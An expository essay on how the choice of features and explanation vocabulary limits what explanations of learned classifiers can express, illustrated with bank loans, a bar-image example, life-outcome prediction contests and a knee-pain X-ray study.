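# How the choice of features limits what explanations of learned classifiers can express

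## Features, classifiers and two limits on explanation

A classifier is a rule that gives each case one label from a fixed set. For example, it might label an X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture", or a loan applicant "will repay" or "will default". In machine learning, an algorithm selects the rule using a sample of past cases whose labels are known. Many of these rules are too large for anyone to read, and the field of explainable AI (XAI), or interpretable machine learning, tries to describe them in terms that people can follow.

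Both the rule and its description depend on an earlier choice of terms. The algorithm works only on a list of measurements of the applicant, and someone decided what to measure. Someone also decided which properties to include in an explanation.

### Raw cases, features and cells

Suppose a bank records whether each loan applicant is under 40 and whether she is employed. The applicant, with all her circumstances, is the *raw case* x. The *label* is what the bank wants to predict, here whether she defaults. The *feature representation* φ is the function that turns the raw case into the values the classifier receives. Each of these values is a *feature*. For a 31-year-old nurse, φ(x) = (under 40, employed).

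A 22-year-old who started a summer job last week has the same φ(x) as the nurse. The raw cases that share a value of φ(x) form a *cell*, and this bank has four. Its classifier depends only on φ(x), so it must treat everyone in a cell alike. If the bank recorded age by decade instead, each new cell would lie inside one of the old ones. One representation is *coarser* than another if its cells are unions of the other's cells, and the other is then *finer*. For some pairs, neither is coarser than the other. For example, "under 40 / 40 or over" and "under 30 / 30 to 50 / over 50" divide the population at different ages.

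With four cells and two labels, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible classifiers. A learning algorithm usually searches only some of them, and the set it searches is its *model class*. Linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, cover 14 of the 16. The two exceptions are the classifier that predicts default for only the young employed and the older unemployed, and its reverse. Decision trees, which apply a sequence of yes/no tests, cover all 16. No model class contains a seventeenth, because it would have to give different labels to cases in the same cell.

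The choice of representation comes before the choice of model class and limits what the model class can express. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict which papayas will taste good. She first decides to describe each papaya by its colour and softness, and only then decides what shape of rule to look for in the plane of those two measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count the encoding as prior knowledge about the problem in its own right.

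The two choices also interact, because how good a feature is depends partly on the model class that will use it. Another of their examples shows this, though it predicts a number instead of a label, a difference that doesn't matter here. Let x₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, let the target be x₁², and let x₂ be the target plus a little noise, uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. Although only x₁ determines the target exactly, the best linear predictor from x₁ is a constant, with a mean squared error of about 0.089, while a linear predictor from x₂ brings the error below 0.00004. If the model can also use squares, x₁ is the better feature because it predicts the target without error.

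### Two things an explanation may be about

A bank turns down a loan applicant, and she asks why. She may want to know why the classifier produced "will default" for her, or why people like her default, if they do. The first question is about the software and the second is about money, jobs and bad luck, but "because you have no job" can pass for an answer to both.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how far the answers can diverge. They studied Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the features. The method reveals the features one at a time, measures how each changes the model's expected output, and averages over every order. It needs a rule for filling in the features not yet revealed. The *interventional* rule ignores their correlation with the revealed ones, while the *observational* rule takes it into account. Chen and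 colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Under the interventional rule, body mass index gets zero credit, as it should if the question is what the model uses. Under the observational rule, it gets some credit because it correlates with features the model does use.

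They then tried both rules on two tasks. For a model of loan default, they reset each applicant's features to the average in order of credit, and the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. That result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional credit is exactly the change that resetting it produces, so the task illustrates the difference between the rules more than it tests it. The second task is more informative. Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, which matters more to a biologist choosing candidates for the next experiment than which genes the model kept.

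They concluded that neither rule is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which presents a method for estimating feature importance without access to the model, still treats this distinction as a well-known tension.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish *model audit* from *scientific inference* by purpose and insist that the two "must not be conflated". An auditor checks the model against the law or known facts, and may care how it behaves on combinations of features that never occur, whereas a scientist wants to use the model to learn about the phenomenon. They also caution that, without further assumptions, even inference done properly reveals associations between features and outcome, not causes.

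*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also gives fairly direct evidence that the features a model relies on need not be the causes of the outcome it predicts. The paper compares how models that predict equally well assign importance to features. With the training data held fixed, models from the same class agreed perfectly (a correlation of 1.000), while models from different classes, such as trees and linear models, often disagreed. Across 93,510 comparisons, the gap in agreement was 0.92 standard deviations, which is large. The bank's choice of model may therefore change which features it cites to applicants, even though the applicants and their reasons for defaulting stay the same.

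### The two limits

The *explanation vocabulary* is the set of terms used to state an explanation, such as features, regions of an image or named concepts. A vocabulary has a limited number of descriptions, so it also sorts raw cases into cells and can be coarse or fine, just as φ can. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the classifier's output depends on.

The bank with four cells might use a classifier that predicts default for anyone under 40 without a job. The faithful explanation of a refusal is then that the applicant is under 40 and not employed, which is a complete account of the classifier's decision. But one applicant in that cell could be a doctoral student whose savings would cover the loan and who would repay it, while another could have lost her job last month, owe money on three credit cards, and go on to default. The explanation is the same for both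 because φ discarded the savings and debts that account for the difference. The *input limit* is that, if a classifier's own features are coarse, an explanation can be entirely faithful to the classifier and still leave out why the outcome occurs.

A better explanation method would not help here. An explanation that the bank refused the second applicant because of her credit cards might describe her prospects accurately, but it would be false about this classifier, which has no access to her debts. Freiesleben and colleagues reach the same conclusion from statistics. Even a perfect predictor captures only how the outcome varies with the recorded features, so if it could not help answer a question, no model trained on real data could either.

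Suppose a second bank records exact age, and its classifier predicts default only for unemployed applicants under 25. Its letters to customers still use the two earlier age bands. The bank refuses an unemployed applicant of 23 and writes that she is "under 40 and not employed". An unemployed applicant of 33 fits the same description and gets the loan, so no rule in those terms can be right about both. If 30% of the unemployed under-40s are under 25, the most accurate single prediction for the group is "approved", which is wrong for that 30%. This is the *vocabulary limit*. An explanation can miss part of the classifier if its vocabulary is coarser than the classifier's features.

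A statement in a given vocabulary can reproduce a classifier exactly if, and only if, the classifier gives the same output for all cases within each of the vocabulary's cells. If the second bank's classifier had used exact ages but changed its output only at 40, the crude letter would have lost nothing. The input limit follows the same rule. A classifier using given features can match outcomes in the world exactly if, and only if, all cases with the same feature values have the same outcome.

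Neither limit implies the other. The first bank can describe its classifier completely and still understand little about default, and the second might send out misleading letters despite having excellent data. Recent criticism of explainable AI is mostly about readers who forget the input limit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) states, "By default, XAI explains the model, not the world." *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adds that an explanation can accurately identify a feature the model relies on without showing whether that feature belongs to the phenomenon, because the explanation draws only on the model.

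### Where someone chooses the terms

People choose a representation in up to three places. The most obvious is the input to the learning algorithm, where φ enters. Another is the vocabulary of a *post hoc* explanation, which an analyst produces after the classifier has been trained. Analysts commonly fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and interpret the surrogate instead.

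The last place to look for features is inside a neural network, a classifier made of many layers of simple numerical units. Researchers try to interpret these units, or combinations of them, as representing things, and they call the results "features" as well. This interpretation involves some choice, because single units often don't correspond to single things. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce an example of one unit in an image network that becomes active for cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

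People can read a short decision tree, or a linear model with a handful of features, directly, so these classifiers don't need a post hoc explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves the word "interpretability" for this kind of readability, meaning how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. An explanation of a readable model normally uses only the model's own features, in which case the vocabulary limit doesn't apply, but the input limit still applies in full.

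Explanations also differ in the terms they use. A *feature-based* explanation assigns credit to the classifier's inputs, as Shapley values do. A *concept-based* explanation uses properties with human names, such as "striped", whether or not they are among the inputs. The two kinds differ only slightly in the bank example, where "employed" is both an input and a named property. The difference is large for an image classifier, because its inputs are pixels and the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Some designers build classifiers that first predict the concepts and then use them to predict the label.

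### Interpretable features

Readability as it stands assumes that the features make sense. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues made this point early in *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), writing that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They had worked with domain experts on five applied projects, the most telling of which was a tool for child-welfare screeners. It used a linear model, which is about as readable as models get, with more than 400 features and a risk score from 1 to 20. People had picked the features by hand and worded them in ordinary language, but most of the screeners' confusion still came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". In another case, the explanation showed that two missing parental dates of birth lowered the risk score, which one expert could not "imagine is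 protective". The explanation may well have been faithful to the model, but it didn't answer her question, which was about families.

Zytek and colleagues concluded that the term "interpretable feature" covers too many things, and split it by whether the user wants to understand the model, the real-world domain, or either.

| Useful for understanding | Property | What the feature must do |
|---|---|---|
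| The model | Predictive | Correlate with the label |
| The model | Model-compatible | Come in a format the model accepts without error |
| The model | Model-ready | Have the final form used in training, including any rescaling |
| The domain | Readable | Use words or codes that users know ("Age", not "x12") |
| The domain | Human-worded | Use the phrasing most natural to users ("the child has no siblings") |
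| The domain | Understandable | Refer to a real-world quantity that users can reason about |
| Either | Meaningful | Give users reason to believe that it relates to the outcome |
| Either | Abstract concept | Combine measurements into a notion from the field, such as a student's "participation" |
| Either | Trackable | Link back to the raw data behind it |
| Either | Simulatable | Let users recompute it from the raw data |

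Some properties imply others. Every human-worded feature is readable, and every simulatable feature is trackable. But a feature can also have one property without another. The logarithm of humidity, for example, is readable but, for most people, not understandable.

The taxonomy is based on field experience with tabular data rather than a controlled comparison of feature sets, and Zytek and colleagues present it as a partial first version. They had little to build on, since only 30 of the 106 papers on interpretable features that they reviewed offered any definition, and only one measured interpretability with users. Later work has kept the grouping. For example, *xMICD* (2026) uses it to motivate a way of turning patients' diagnosis codes into features for clinical models.

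Both limits apply when features in the taxonomy are made easier to understand. An explanation that uses anything other than the model-ready features may be less faithful to the model. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model of reoffending that raises the predicted risk for Black defendants, and a developer who groups race under a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". The explanation becomes easier to read but no longer shows the effect of race, which is a dishonest use of the vocabulary limit. Training the model only on features that people already find meaningful would avoid the mismatch, but the model could not then pick up patterns that nobody expected, some of which might be real.

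## What a classifier cannot learn from coarse features

### The argument from cells

The input limit implies that no faithful explanation of the first bank's refusals can cite an applicant's savings or debts. This conclusion depends on two premises.

1. The classifier receives a case only through its features, so its output is a function of φ(x).
2. To explain an output by a fact about the case is to claim that the output depends on that fact, so that a change in the fact could change the output.

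Premise 1 implies that the classifier gives the same output for the doctoral student with savings and the applicant with three credit cards. It then follows from premise 2 that an explanation of either refusal is wrong about the classifier if it cites a difference between the two applicants.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, as long as φ includes everything that reaches the software. In practice, the official list of features may omit something, such as a code for missing answers, and a feature may contain more information than its name suggests. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case from a contest to predict births in the Netherlands. The national statistics office's method for identifying unregistered couples who live together may have let some information about the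 outcome into the features. Some classifiers also add random noise to their outputs, so two people in the same cell can get different answers, but both had the same chance of getting each answer.

Premise 2 rules out only explanations that cite differences which leave the features unchanged, so a fact that isn't a feature can still explain a decision if it changed one. Suppose an applicant was refused a loan after she fell ill and lost her job as a result. Illness isn't one of the bank's features, but if she had stayed well, she would have kept her job and got the loan. It is therefore true that the bank refused her because she fell ill. Her illness mattered because it moved her from one cell to another. It makes no difference between her and a healthy applicant of the same age who is also out of work, because both are in the same cell.

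A harder objection concerns training. Suppose the bank's algorithm learned to refuse young unemployed applicants because most past borrowers in that cell had run up card debts and defaulted. Then card debt, which isn't a feature either, is part of the reason the bank refuses the doctoral student today. This explains why the classifier follows this rule, but it concerns other people's debts and applies equally to everyone in the cell, so it doesn't distinguish the student from the applicant with three credit cards. Nor could anyone discover it by testing the classifier, because the algorithm was given only the features and the labels. Someone would have to find out what the past borrowers owed.

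### The best classifier for a given set of features

The argument shows that something is lost, but not how much. We can measure the loss in an example with known probabilities. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) provides one in which the raw cases are black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. In the version used here, the four kinds of image are equally common. The label is 1 with probability 0 for images with neither bar, 1/3 for those with only a vertical bar, 2/3 for those with only a horizontal bar, and 1 for those with both.

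A representation that records which bars are present has four cells. It discards a great deal, including where the bars are, but this doesn't make prediction worse because their position is unrelated to the label. Chalupka and colleagues group images by the probability of the label given the image, and call this grouping the *observational partition*. A representation can be as coarse as that partition and still predict the label equally well.

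The *Bayes-optimal classifier* for a representation is the most accurate classifier that can use it, given unlimited data and a free choice of function. It predicts the more common label in each cell. If p is the chance of label 1 in a cell, this prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. With both bars recorded, the four cells give 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1, so the best accuracy is 5/6. The errors all occur in the two cells where the features leave the label uncertain.

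Now suppose the representation records only whether an image has a horizontal bar. Half the images with one are "horizontal only" and half are "both", so their chance of label 1 is the average of 2/3 and 1, which is 5/6. For the other images, the chance is 1/6, so the best accuracy is again 5/6. If the representation records only the vertical bar, the chance of label 1 is 2/3 for images with one and 1/3 for the rest, and the best accuracy falls to 2/3.

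| Features recorded | Chance of label 1 in each cell | Best accuracy | Lowest squared error | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bars | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 5/6 | 0.111 | 0.541 bits |
| Horizontal bar only | 1/6, 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.139 | 0.350 bits |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.082 bits |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0 bits |

Going by accuracy alone, one would conclude that the vertical bar is useless to anyone who already knows about the horizontal one. That is a mistake. Among images with a horizontal bar, the vertical bar separates those that are certain to have label 1 from those with a chance of 2/3. Accuracy doesn't register the difference because both chances are above one half, so the prediction is the same. (When only the vertical bar is recorded, each cell mixes images on opposite sides of one half, and accuracy does suffer.)

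Whether this matters depends on how people use the output. Suppose someone should act only when label 1 is at least 90% likely. With both features, she acts on a quarter of the images and is always right. With the horizontal bar alone, the probability of label 1 never exceeds 5/6, so she never acts.

### Grouping loss

Squared error is lower when both bars are recorded than when only the horizontal bar is. The classifier now outputs a probability, and its error on a case is the squared distance between that probability and the label, 0 or 1. In a cell where the chance of label 1 is p, the best output is p, and the expected error is p(1 − p). With both bars recorded, the expected errors in the four cells are 0, 2/9, 2/9 and 0, which average 1/9, or 0.111. With only the horizontal bar, the expected error is 5/6 × 1/6, or 0.139.

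The increase has a simple form. Let q be the chance of label 1 given the finer features, and let q̄ be the average of q within a coarse cell. The coarse classifier can do no better than output q̄, at a cost of q̄(1 − q̄), whereas the finer one would output q, at an average cost of q(1 − q). The difference is

q̄(1 − q̄) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − q̄²,

and the right-hand side is the variance of q within the cell. The loss from coarsening is therefore the average variance of the true probabilities within cells, and the name for it is *grouping loss*. With only the horizontal bar, the true probabilities lie 1/6 above or below their cell's average, so the grouping loss is 1/36, or 0.028, exactly the gap between 0.111 and 0.139. With only the vertical bar they lie 1/3 away, and the loss is 1/9.

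In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) apply the same idea to groups of cases that get the same score from a classifier, whatever their features. They split the total error into three parts: calibration loss, grouping loss and the irreducible loss that remains even when the true probabilities are known. A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, 60% of the cases it scores at 0.6 have the label. Those cases can still have different true probabilities, though users often assume that each has a 60% chance. In the paper's example, a group of patients with a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6 could include a subgroup who all have cancer and another in which only 20% do. The horizontal-bar classifier's scores of 5/6 and 1/6 likewise aren't the true probability for any image, even though the classifier is calibrated and as accurate as possible.

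In real data the true probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide cases with similar scores into regions of the feature space and compare how often the label occurs in each. This comparison misses differences within a region, so it captures only part of the loss. They found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. That finding doesn't by itself show that the features caused the loss, because a network may give the same score to cases it could have separated using its input.

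### Why later processing cannot repair the loss

Information theory gives a more general version of the same result. The *entropy* of a yes/no label with chance p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is one bit for a fair coin and zero when the label is certain. The *mutual information* between the features and the label is the label's entropy minus its average entropy within cells:

I(Y; φ(X)) = H(Y) − H(Y | φ(X)).

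Mutual information measures how much knowing the features reduces, on average, uncertainty about the label. Half of the images have label 1, so the label has one bit of entropy. Within the cells of the horizontal-bar representation, the average entropy is 0.650 bits, so the mutual information is 0.350 bits.

The *data-processing inequality* states that processing a case cannot add information about the label:

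I(Y; φ(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Anyone who knows X can work out φ(X), so the information X gives about the label Y is the information φ(X) gives plus whatever X adds for someone who already knows the cell, I(Y; X | φ(X)). This second term cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the cases within each cell have the same chance of the label. For the horizontal bar alone, it is 0.541 − 0.350 = 0.191 bits. The second term is also the grouping loss if one scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true label.

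The inequality also applies to each later step. If a network receives only φ(X), none of its layers can contain more information about the label than φ(X) does, and neither can an explanation computed from the network, provided that nothing else about the case enters along the way. If a bank also looks up its applicants' debts in a credit register, it has changed φ, and the inequality holds for the new φ.

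More data doesn't help either. In a hypothetical second world, the vertical bar is irrelevant, and the chance of label 1 is 5/6 for any image with a horizontal bar and 1/6 for any other. Someone who records only the horizontal bar and the label will find the same frequencies in this world as in the original one. With a million more images, she could estimate those frequencies more precisely, but she still couldn't tell which world she is in. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) puts such situations at level 0 of a scale of learnability, where different hypotheses produce identical observations and no amount of data can distinguish them.

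The bar example also shows where the training objection leads. The horizontal-bar classifier outputs 5/6 because half of the training images with a horizontal bar also had a vertical one. If four in five had, it would output 0.93. The vertical bar is thus part of the reason for the number, although adding or removing a vertical bar in a given image does nothing to the output. (In the set-up of Chalupka and colleagues it does nothing to the chance of the label either, since the vertical bar only accompanies a hidden cause, but that is a separate point about causes.)

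### Two other reasons for poor predictions

A classifier can do badly even when its features contain everything it needs. One possible reason is that its model class cannot express the rule. Suppose there are two yes/no features, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is present. This rule is called *exclusive-or*. The features determine the label, so a table with four rows would classify every case correctly. An *additive* model gives points for each of the two feature values and compares the total, s, with a threshold, t. No additive model can express exclusive-or, which is one of the two classifiers that linear models missed among the 16 in the first bank.

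The classifier gets the rule right only if s(1,0) and s(0,1) both exceed t, and s(0,0) and s(1,1) are both at most t. The first two scores would then sum to more than 2t, and the last two to at most 2t. But the two sums are equal, because each adds up the points for both values of both features, so no choice of points satisfies all four conditions.

If the four combinations are equally common, the additive model that minimises squared error outputs 1/2 for every case. Each feature alone has zero bits of mutual information with the label, but the pair has one bit, which is all the information in the label. An analyst who saw only the model's output might wrongly conclude that the features are worthless. To make use of them, she could switch to a decision tree or give the additive model a third feature that is 1 when both of the others are 1. The new feature adds no information, by the data-processing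 inequality, and divides no cell. It only puts the existing information in a form that the model can use, much as squaring x₁ did in the textbook example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David.

Zhao defines a rule as expressible in a class of functions if some function in the class is correct on every input, and stresses that this definition is meaningful only for a restricted class. Coarse features restrict the class in a way that changing the model cannot remove.

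Scarce data is the other possible reason. Each yes/no feature doubles the number of cells, so 10 features make 1,024 cells and 30 make more than a billion. If ten irrelevant yes/no features are added to the two bars, the four cells become 4,096. With 4,096 training images, one in each cell, a table that outputs the average label in each cell can only repeat the one label observed there. Its expected squared error is 2p(1 − p) in each cell, or 0.222 on average, twice the Bayes-optimal 0.111. That is no better than the vertical bar alone would do with unlimited data. With the same 4,096 images, a table based on the horizontal bar alone would come very close to its minimum error of 0.139. So when data is limited, a coarser representation can predict better than a finer one that would beat it with unlimited data, and finding that extra features don't help doesn't show that they carry no information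 about the label.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best-known test of how well a large number of features can predict an outcome (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, caregivers, teachers and eventually the children at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, and had visited homes and given tests. The organisers released 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. They released six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and withheld the other half's outcomes for evaluation. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", the household's eviction and material hardship, and the main caregiver's layoff and job training.

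The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods. They scored the entries by R², which is 0 for predictions no better than the average of the training data and 1 for perfect predictions. In the bar example, the vertical bar alone would score 0.11 and the horizontal bar 0.44. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did nearly as well with four variables chosen by one expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an age-9 measure of the outcome or something close to it.

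Salganik and colleagues also found that the entries' predictions were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth, and that combining them brought no substantial gain. Errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. These results count against the idea that one of the teams had picked a bad model class, but they don't show whether the features lacked the information or the samples were too small for anyone to find it.

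In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) went back to the families to find out. They start from essentially the argument from cells. People who share all feature values are "observationally identical", and the best prediction for any of them is the group's average outcome. Prediction error then has two parts. Irreducible error, as they call it, is the variation in outcomes among observationally identical people, so it includes grouping loss as well as chance. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the group's true average.

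Researchers conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families, concentrating on children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction. The person leading each interview didn't know how the child had done. Some of the causes they heard about happened too late to be recorded in any feature. A girl they call Bella did badly at school after her father died and her mother became depressed. Other causes were present before age 9, but the survey didn't cover them. Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school and grandparents who took her and her mother in. Her grade average was 3.75, against a predicted 3.04.

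Hennessey's case comes closest to the bank example. When she was 9, the survey asked how close she felt to her mother, and she chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes kicked her out of the house. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25. The model could not distinguish her from a child who gave the same answer but merely got on badly with her mother.

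These stories show that all three happen, but not how much of the error each accounts for. The interviewers chose families largely because the prediction had been wrong, and people who look back on a bad outcome tend to find a reason for it. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have improved the predictions much. They also think learning error may be large. There were 2,121 training cases, and even if every feature had only two values, the number of possible cells would far exceed the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert could cut the list to 1,000 features and allow interactions only between pairs, there would still be 500,500 quantities to estimate.

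With so many features, almost certainly no two families in the study shared a cell, so it would be misleading to cite the Challenge as a plain case of coarse features. In the sample, the representation was about as fine as it could be, but it often separated families by features that had little to do with what went wrong at age 15. The number of features is a poor guide to how much variation remains within cells, and a model that has to pool thousands of one-family cells loses much of the fineness anyway.

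Poor prediction doesn't seem to be limited to the six outcomes the organisers chose. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with over 15,000 features and up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a regression on a single feature was 0.01. The results so far cover only half of the sample, and each model used at most 50 features, so they don't rule out patterns in which hundreds of answers each contribute a little.

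Some outcomes were much easier to predict. For height at 15, a regression on the child's sex reached an R² of 0.33. Cantrell and colleagues then added the child's height percentile at 9. With these two features, which both bear directly on the outcome, the R² rose to 0.62, the same as their best procedure achieved with the whole dataset.

### Finding out which limit binds

Poor predictions can come from coarse features, a limited model class or scarce data, and each problem responds differently to changes in the set-up. If data is scarce, errors should keep falling as the sample grows. If the model class is too limited, a more flexible one should do better, given enough data. If neither change helps but a new feature does, the old features were too coarse.

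When there are few cells and many cases, we can directly measure the lowest error that the features allow. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) does this with a lookup table that predicts the average outcome in each cell. The table can take any form, so with enough data it approximates the best prediction possible from the features, and any gap between a theory's performance and the table's comes from the theory. An earlier paper, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), applied this method to how people perceive randomness and found that leading economic theories captured only about 13–15% of the predictable variation. Without this comparison, a reader might have attributed the theories' poor predictions to noise in human behaviour.

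A lookup table gives no information about features that aren't in it. In the bar example, a table with one column for the horizontal bar would reach a squared error of 0.139, and nothing in the table would indicate that 0.111 was possible. The improvement shows up only when the vertical bar is added as a second column. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* proposes studying the value of new measurements in the same way. With thousands of features, researchers cannot build a complete table and have to rely on indirect evidence.

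The Dutch contest is the most thorough attempt at this. Teams used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child in 2021–2023. In one version of the task, 147 researchers used a rich survey, with outcomes for 987 people in the training data. In the other, a smaller group used government registers covering the whole target population of about 6 million, with about 4 million in the training data. Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model correctly predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best register model 0.59.

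Gains from adding people became marginal beyond about 100,000 in the registers and shrank beyond about 1,000 in the survey. The model class does not seem to have been the main obstacle either. On the registers, a network designed for sequences of life events and a fine-tuned large language model both scored 0.57, slightly below an ordinary ensemble of decision trees. The best five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

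Changing the features made a bigger difference. The survey asked people whether and when they intended to have children, which no register records. That variable alone scored 0.64, against 0.25 for a standard set of demographic variables, and when Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the models without it, their scores dropped substantially. With data on about a thousand people, the survey model did at least as well as the register model did with data on four million. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's F1, but its F1 was still 0.63 after they corrected for this. On the same group of people, its squared error was also 0.03 lower than the register model's.

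That comparison is better evidence for the input limit than anything in the Fragile Families data, because a lack of cases can't explain why the registers didn't predict better than the survey. It still isn't conclusive. A better method might infer people's intentions from patterns in their records, and adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people covered by both, partly because of the larger register sample.

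Some of the remaining error must come from chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were fully known, and left conception, miscarriage and failed contraception to chance. The best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births were attributed to failed contraception. Better features or methods could close only part of the gap between 0.76 and that maximum, because the simulation leaves out all other chance events, such as meeting a partner or losing a job.

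Adding a feature that lowers the error proves that the old features were too coarse, but however many features fail to lower it, another might still work. Yan and Rahal (2024) make this point in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, with the interview study as one of their examples. They divide avoidable error into the parts that a better model, better measurement of the features, and better measurement of the outcome would each remove. They argue that nobody can tell how much of the error is chance until researchers have eliminated all three.

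## Why "unexplained" depends on the features measured

Yan and Rahal's warning about prediction error also applies to differences between groups. Researchers often find that two groups differ in some outcome, control for the features they have measured, and attribute the rest of the gap, the *unexplained remainder*, to something else. This remainder depends on the chosen features as much as on the groups.

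### A gap within a cell

Suppose a clinic rates pain from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst, and grades the damage in each knee as mild or severe. Among patients with mild damage, the average pain rating is 42 in group A and 34 in group B. Comparing patients with the same grade controls for the grade, so a researcher reports that knee damage cannot explain the 8-point difference.

But the grade doesn't account for a small lesion. In both groups, patients with mild damage average 50 if they have the lesion and 30 if they don't. The lesion occurs in 60% of group A's patients with mild damage and 20% of group B's, which gives the averages of 42 and 34. Once the clinic records the lesion, the unexplained gap falls to zero, even though the patients' knees and pain are the same as before.

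In general, if the outcome depends only on a finer feature v, the gap inside a coarse cell is

sum over v of (average outcome for v) × (share of A with v − share of B with v).

Here that is 50 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.4 = 8. The gap depends on how unevenly the groups are spread within the cell, while grouping loss depends on how much the cases in a cell vary. If 40% of each group had the lesion, patients with the same grade would still differ in an important way, but there would be no gap between the groups.

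Better measurement can also increase the remainder. Suppose that only 20% of group A and 60% of group B have the lesion, and that stress adds 8 points to the pain of everyone in group A. Both groups then average 42, so a researcher who has only the grade finds no gap. Once the clinic records the lesion, the researcher can compare patients with the same lesion status, and finds that those in group A average 8 points more pain.

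### Pain and the radiologist's grade

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) studied why Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, than white patients do. The cause might be worse damage in the knee or something outside it, such as stress or isolation. The answer affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy act on the knee and psychosocial help does not. Earlier researchers had controlled for the damage visible on X-rays and found that most of the gap in pain remained, which suggested a cause outside the knee.

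The usual measure of damage was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of an X-ray from 0 to 4. Doctors developed it decades ago in white British populations. Pierson and colleagues suspected that it missed some physical causes of pain in other groups.

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study at five American sites of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The sample had 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Patients answered questions about pain during everyday movements, and their answers were scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than other patients, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

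Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network on X-rays from 2,877 of the patients to predict the reported pain. During training, the network also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, which was meant to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. Its only input was the image. For the remaining 1,295 patients, they then fitted the regression

pain = a + b × severity + d × group,

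once with the grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction. The coefficient d is the gap that remains.

| Groups compared | Gap with no control | Gap after controlling for the grade | Gap after controlling for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% removed) | 6.1 (43% removed) |
| Income below $50,000 and others | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% removed) | 2.9 (32% removed) |
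| No college degree and others | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% removed) | 3.7 (30% removed) |

The 95% confidence intervals for the share of the racial gap explained were 3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network's score. Someone with only the grade might have attributed 91% of the gap to causes outside the knee. With the network's score, which is computed from the same X-rays, that figure falls to 57%.

Even the 57% may not all come from outside the knee. An X-ray shows bone well and soft tissue poorly, so some of the 57% could come from knee damage that no X-ray would reveal.

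### The wrong distinctions

The network's score is continuous and the grade has only five levels, so the score might have done better just because it was finer. To test this, Pierson and colleagues cut the score into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades. The binned score still removed 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.7 times for the full score. It accounted for 15% of the variance in pain, compared with 16% for the full score and 10% for the grade.

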